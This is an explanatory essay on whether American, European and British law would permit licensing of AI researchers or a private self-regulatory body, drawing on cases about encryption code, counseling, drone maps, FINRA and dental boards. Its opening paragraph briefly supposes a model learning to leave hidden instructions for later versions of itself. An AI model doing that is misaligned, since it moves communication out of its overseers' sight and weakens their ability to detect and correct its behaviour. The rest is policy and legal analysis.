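The project license worked here because Rao had anticipated the fault. If the model had instead learned to leave hidden instructions for later versions of itself, no limit in the license might have covered it, and the evaluator would have had to rely on a general duty to report anything unexpected. The license also ends when the research does, so the company needs separate permission to sell the finished model to hospitals.

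## Would the law allow governments or industry bodies to license AI researchers?

In Britain, Parliament could create Anita Rao's three licenses by passing an Act. American legislators would have less freedom, because a court could strike down all or part of the law. American courts would probably uphold a license requirement for directing a very large training run, but probably not one for publishing research about such a run. An industry body that issued licenses would need close government supervision. No American court appears to have ruled on a license for AI developers, so these predictions rest on cases about encryption, counseling, drone maps, stockbrokers and dentists.

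### Code as speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", a rule that requires people to get official permission before they speak. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The government told him he needed an export license first.

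The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided his case, *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, in 1999. The judges ruled two to one that the license requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. They also objected that officials could refuse a license on vague grounds of national security, had no firm final deadline, and didn't have to defend a refusal in court.

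*Bernstein* has limited value as a precedent because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling later that year so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. But in 2000 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

The *Bernstein* judges left open whether the same protection covers object code, which machines run and people can hardly read. A model's weights look more like object code, since nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument. But researchers who publish weights share a scientific result that others can study. No appeals court appears to have decided whether publishing weights is speech.

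### What a board may tell professionals to say

A government can't avoid First Amendment limits by declaring AI engineering a profession. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), California defended a law that made pregnancy clinics display certain notices by arguing that it had more freedom to regulate "professional speech". The Supreme Court refused to recognize that category. It accepted that a state may require businesses to disclose plain facts about their services, and may regulate professional conduct in ways that incidentally affect speech, such as making a surgeon explain the risks of an operation.

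The Supreme Court went further in *Chiles v. Salazar* (March 2026). Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor in Colorado who only talks with her clients, challenged a state law that forbade counselors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity but allowed them to offer acceptance and support. Lower courts had treated her counseling as professional conduct and asked only whether the law was rational. Eight of the nine justices held that the law, as applied to her conversations, favored one viewpoint over another. They sent the case back for the lower courts to apply a much stricter test rather than striking down the law.

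An AI licensing board could probably still set an exam. The Supreme Court observed that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with people's qualifications, and said that a state's interest in those qualifications doesn't entitle it to dictate people's opinions. A board could therefore test whether an engineer knows how to measure a model's failure rate. It would face serious legal trouble if it suspended her for telling a client that open-weight models are safe, or for telling a newspaper that her employer's model is unsafe.

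*Chiles* also makes professional guidelines like those Sharma wants harder to enforce. The Court said that the prevailing standard of care can't set the limits of what a professional may say, and pointed out that American psychiatrists once classed homosexuality as a mental disorder. A board could more safely defend in court a guideline about how engineers test a model than one about what they advise. Malpractice suits are less open to this challenge because the patient or customer must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury.

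Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that a rule restricting speech by subject but not by viewpoint would raise a harder question. A rule barring unlicensed people from giving hospitals paid advice about AI safety might fit that description. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented because she thought states should be able to regulate medical treatment even when it consists of words. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Raises Challenges for State Regulation* (2026) reported that the decision raises questions for licensing boards in any field where harmful practice can involve speech.

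### A license for drone maps

The closest appeals court ruling on technical work concerns Michael Jones, a drone photographer in North Carolina. He advertised aerial maps that builders could use to measure distances and heights. The state's surveying board told him that this was surveying without a license, which is a misdemeanor. Someone without a college degree could need seven to nine years of supervised experience and at least two exams to get the license.

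Jones sued, and in May 2024 the Fourth Circuit ruled for the board in *360 Virtual Drone Services v. Ritter*. The judges asked whether the work had economic, legal, health or safety consequences, whether the speech took place in a traditionally public place, and whether the law targeted unpopular views. A faulty map can do real damage, and they cited a case in which a court ordered part of a condominium building removed because it crossed a boundary by 13.2 inches. They therefore treated the licensing law as a rule about professional conduct. The same court had earlier struck down Charleston's license for tour guides, because a tour consists largely of talking to people on public streets.

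Because the judges classed mapmaking as conduct, North Carolina needed to show only a substantial interest and a reasonable fit between that interest and the law. It didn't have to prove that milder measures had failed. Some other appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, which covers San Francisco, have been even more lenient. *Chiles* may have cast doubt on that approach.

In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Jones's lawyers, Guidry, Gedge and Knight (2024), asked the Supreme Court to reverse the ruling. They argued that judges can reach almost any answer with an open-ended list of factors, and that appeals courts were using incompatible tests. They also listed cases in which officials had used licensing laws against speech. In one, Oregon's engineering board fined Mats Järlström after he criticized the timing of yellow traffic lights and called himself an engineer. A federal judge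 ruled in his favor in 2018. Under a badly written law, an AI licensing board could similarly fine an unlicensed critic for publishing calculations about a model's safety.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Jones's appeal on 20 April 2026, three weeks after *Chiles*, according to Law360's *360 Virtual Drone Services LLC v. Andrew Ritter*. The refusal leaves the Fourth Circuit's ruling in force but doesn't endorse it. Under *Chiles*, judges must ask whether a law regulates speech in the case before them, whatever it does in other cases. Another court could apply that test to a map and decide that Jones was right.

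### Publishing research and running a training run

The Fourth Circuit quoted a legal treatise that says a state may require a license to practice law but not to write a law review article. AI research includes work of both kinds, so whether the law would allow a license depends heavily on which activities require one.

| Activity | How an American court would probably treat a license requirement |
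|---|---|
| Publishing a paper about a training method | As a prior restraint, and almost certainly invalid |
| Publishing source code | As a limit on speech, though the government could argue that it was regulating what the code does |
| Publishing a model's weights | Undecided |
| Giving paid advice about AI safety | Undecided if the rule only tests competence, and probably invalid if it favors a viewpoint |
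| Directing a training run above a set size | As a rule about conduct, and probably valid |

If Congress required a license to direct a training run of more than 10^26 operations, an unlicensed researcher could still publish papers, criticize the law and train small models. Whether she needed a license would depend on how much computing she used, not on what she wanted to say. Similarly, the Supreme Court says in *Chiles* that a city can ban outdoor fires for safety reasons even though the ban also stops someone from burning a flag in protest.

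A developer could reply that training is how it makes something that will speak to the public. Courts have protected the means of speech before, as in 1983, when the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use. The argument would be fairly strong if the license required the developer to train its model to express approved political opinions, but much weaker if the license only required the developer to keep the model's monitoring switched on.

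This distinction gives Sharma's exemption for research some legal value, but she exempts more than the Constitution seems to require. Training a dangerous model is the same activity whether the laboratory later publishes a paper, sells the model or keeps it secret.

### Can Congress give this power to a private body?

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may let a private body help regulate an industry only if a government agency keeps control. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a brokerage firm used this doctrine to challenge FINRA, the private body that regulates brokers.

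In 2022 FINRA penalized Alpine, a brokerage firm, and ordered it to stop certain practices. FINRA later accused Alpine of violating that order and began a fast-track proceeding to expel it. Expulsion could have put the firm out of business before the SEC reviewed the decision. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, found that Alpine would probably win its argument that FINRA can't "unilaterally expel a member", according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). The court ordered that no expulsion could take effect until the SEC had reviewed it or Alpine's time to request a review had run out.

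The ruling was preliminary and narrow. The law firm Stradley Ronon says it covers only expulsions under the fast procedure. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *The D.C. Circuit Clips One of FINRA's Wings* explains that the majority avoided the larger question of whether FINRA has too much executive power. Judge Justin Walker, who dissented in part, would have stopped FINRA's enforcement altogether.

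In the Thursday case, an AI SRO that wanted to expel the developer on Friday would have to wait for its government supervisor. The model would stay on sale in the meantime unless the supervisor could suspend it. *Alpine* doesn't settle whether an SRO could immediately revoke an individual safety officer's license. She would have a similar argument, since losing the license could bar her from working at any frontier developer.

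The legality of a private regulator also depends on what powers its government supervisor has. In 2020 Congress authorized a private body to write and enforce safety rules for horse racing under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Two years later the Fifth Circuit held the arrangement unconstitutional, mainly because the FTC could approve or reject the rules but not change them. Congress then gave the FTC the power to change them. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted the amended rulemaking process but still objected to the private body's enforcement powers, which two other appeals courts had allowed. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told lower courts to reconsider the dispute.

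Thomas gave his SRO's supervisor final authority over rules with this doctrine in mind. He also let the supervisor enforce the rules directly, because he thinks that leaving enforcement entirely to a private body would raise the same constitutional problem. This answers the objection about delegation well, provided the supervisor reviews the most serious penalties before they take effect. The Cato Institute would require an agency to review every sanction, even a modest fine, before it takes effect.

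### Who appoints the regulators?

Morgan, a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for free enterprise, raised a different objection in August 2026, based on the Constitution's Appointments Clause. Under the clause, the president appoints senior federal officers with the Senate's consent, and Congress may let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint less senior ones. Morgan argues that FINRA's staff examine firms and enforce federal law without being appointed in either way, and that a similar body for AI would have the same defect. His organization made the argument about FINRA in a brief in another case, *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

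Thomas published his design a week before Morgan's article and doesn't discuss the Appointments Clause. Approval by a supervisor is a weaker answer to Morgan, whose objection is about who exercises the power as well as how closely the government checks it. A defender of the SRO would have to show that its staff are not federal officers. A 2010 Supreme Court case about the PCAOB, the public board that oversees auditors, provides some support for this. The Court contrasted private SROs with the PCAOB, which the government had created and whose members it appointed.

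An AI SRO might resemble the PCAOB more than FINRA does. FINRA grew out of an industry association, while Congress would create the AI body by statute and the supervisor could veto candidates for its board. If a court decided that the board's members were federal officers, they would have to be appointed as the Constitution requires. The court would probably also strike down Thomas's rule that only the board can remove its members, which is his main protection against political control.

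Neither objection applies to an ordinary government licensing board. Sharma's federal board would need properly appointed members, which Congress could easily arrange.

### Boards run by practitioners

A state licensing board can still break competition law. North Carolina's dental board had eight members, six of them practicing dentists. When salons and shopping-mall kiosks began to whiten teeth for less than dentists charged, the board sent at least 47 letters telling people to stop. Many warned that practicing dentistry without a license was a crime, and the cheaper providers left the market.

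The FTC accused North Carolina's dental board of illegally suppressing competition. The board replied that it was a state agency, and that antitrust law doesn't stop states from limiting competition. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected that defense 6–3. If people who work in an occupation control its licensing board, the board shares the state's immunity only when the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must actually review the substance of the board's decisions, not just have the power to do so, must be able to veto or change them, and must not work in the market the board regulates.

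A state AI board might draw most of its members from frontier developers. If it told a start-up that adapting an open-weight model was unlicensed AI engineering, and no state official had properly reviewed the decision, the board would lack antitrust immunity and the start-up could sue. The start-up would still have to prove that the decision unreasonably restrained competition. The Supreme Court didn't say how many practitioners it takes to control a board, so adding one or two lay members may not be enough to preserve the board's immunity.

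### Why rival developers may need an exemption

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If five frontier developers agreed to test every new model for an extra month, customers would wait longer for new models, and a court might treat the agreement as a restriction on supply.

The developers could not defend the delay simply by arguing that it made people safer. The National Society of Professional Engineers, which now wants licensing standards to cover AI, once barred its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that such competition would lead to cheap and dangerous engineering. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defense because Congress had already decided in favor of competition.

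The antitrust risk of cooperation depends on what developers agree to do. Telling one another about a fault in their models' monitoring is less risky because they can still compete on price and release dates. A shared testing method is usually defensible if they choose it on technical grounds and let outsiders use it. An agreement on when to release models, or to refuse to deal with companies that release early, is much riskier. No court appears to have decided how antitrust law applies to a safety agreement between frontier developers.

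Congress could remove most of the doubt by writing an exemption into the law that created the SRO, as Thomas proposes. A careful exemption would cover safety tests, incident reports and the release conditions that the supervisor had approved, but not prices, engineers' pay or developers' promises not to hire one another's staff. Otherwise, developers that met to discuss how many safety officers to license could also agree to hold down those officers' pay.

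### Europe and Britain

Before licensing AI developers, a European Union country would have to show that the license was proportionate. Directive 2018/958 requires this before a government restricts who can enter a profession or how they practice it. The government must identify an aim in the public interest, such as public safety, and show that the restriction would help achieve it and that no milder rule would be enough. Protecting the incomes of people already in the profession is not an acceptable aim.

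The government must also explain, with evidence, why existing laws don't deal with the risk. For AI, it would have to say what a personal license would add to the duties that the AI Act puts on companies. If Germany proposed a two-year qualification for everyone who trains a model, it would struggle to justify requiring it of an analyst who forecasts a supermarket's sales. It might be able to justify a short exam for people who direct frontier training runs, but it would still have to consider the qualifications that engineers had earned in France.

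European competition law also applies to professional bodies. In *Wouters* (2002), the EU's highest court allowed the Dutch bar to forbid partnerships between lawyers and accountants, because the bar could reasonably consider the rule necessary for the proper practice of law. An AI body could try the same defense, though a handful of rival companies would probably find it harder to make than a national bar would.

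The directive no longer binds Britain. Parliament can create a regulated profession by passing an Act that names a regulator, reserves a job title or a type of work, and sets penalties for violations. Ministers can regulate a new health care profession by an order that Parliament approves, as they did for physician associates in 2024. That power doesn't extend to AI, so a compulsory license for developers would need a new Act. A royal charter like that of BCS, the computing institute, would not be enough.

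British courts could declare that such an Act violated the right to free expression, but they couldn't strike it down. An industry body would still have to obey British competition law unless Parliament exempted it.

### Features that would make a license or an SRO easier to defend

A personal license would be legally safest if it covered only a few physical or technical actions, such as directing a large training run, copying unreleased weights or switching off a model's safeguards. The law should expressly leave people free to publish papers and source code, to criticize models and to call themselves AI researchers. If Congress also wanted to license the publication of weights, it should put that rule in a separate part of the law, so that a court could strike it down without ending the rest of the scheme.

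*Bernstein* suggests some protections for applicants. The board should publish objective criteria, decide within a fixed number of days, give reasons for a refusal and allow a prompt appeal to a court. It should discipline engineers for what they did or failed to do, such as skipping a required test, and not for their opinions about the results. It should also keep evidence of the harm that unlicensed work has caused. Some American judges will demand that evidence even for a rule about conduct, and a European government would need it from the start.

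An SRO's supervisor should be able to rewrite the SRO's rules and should review, before it takes effect, any decision that would put a company out of business or a person out of work. Congress could answer part of Morgan's objection by having a department head appoint the officials who bring serious cases, but this would make the SRO less private and more open to political pressure.

Prior review makes it hard to act quickly in an emergency, so the government supervisor should have the power to stop a model at once. In the Thursday case, the SRO's inspectors could learn of the four failed runs on Monday and recommend a halt, but an official with the power to order one would have to read their report before Thursday.
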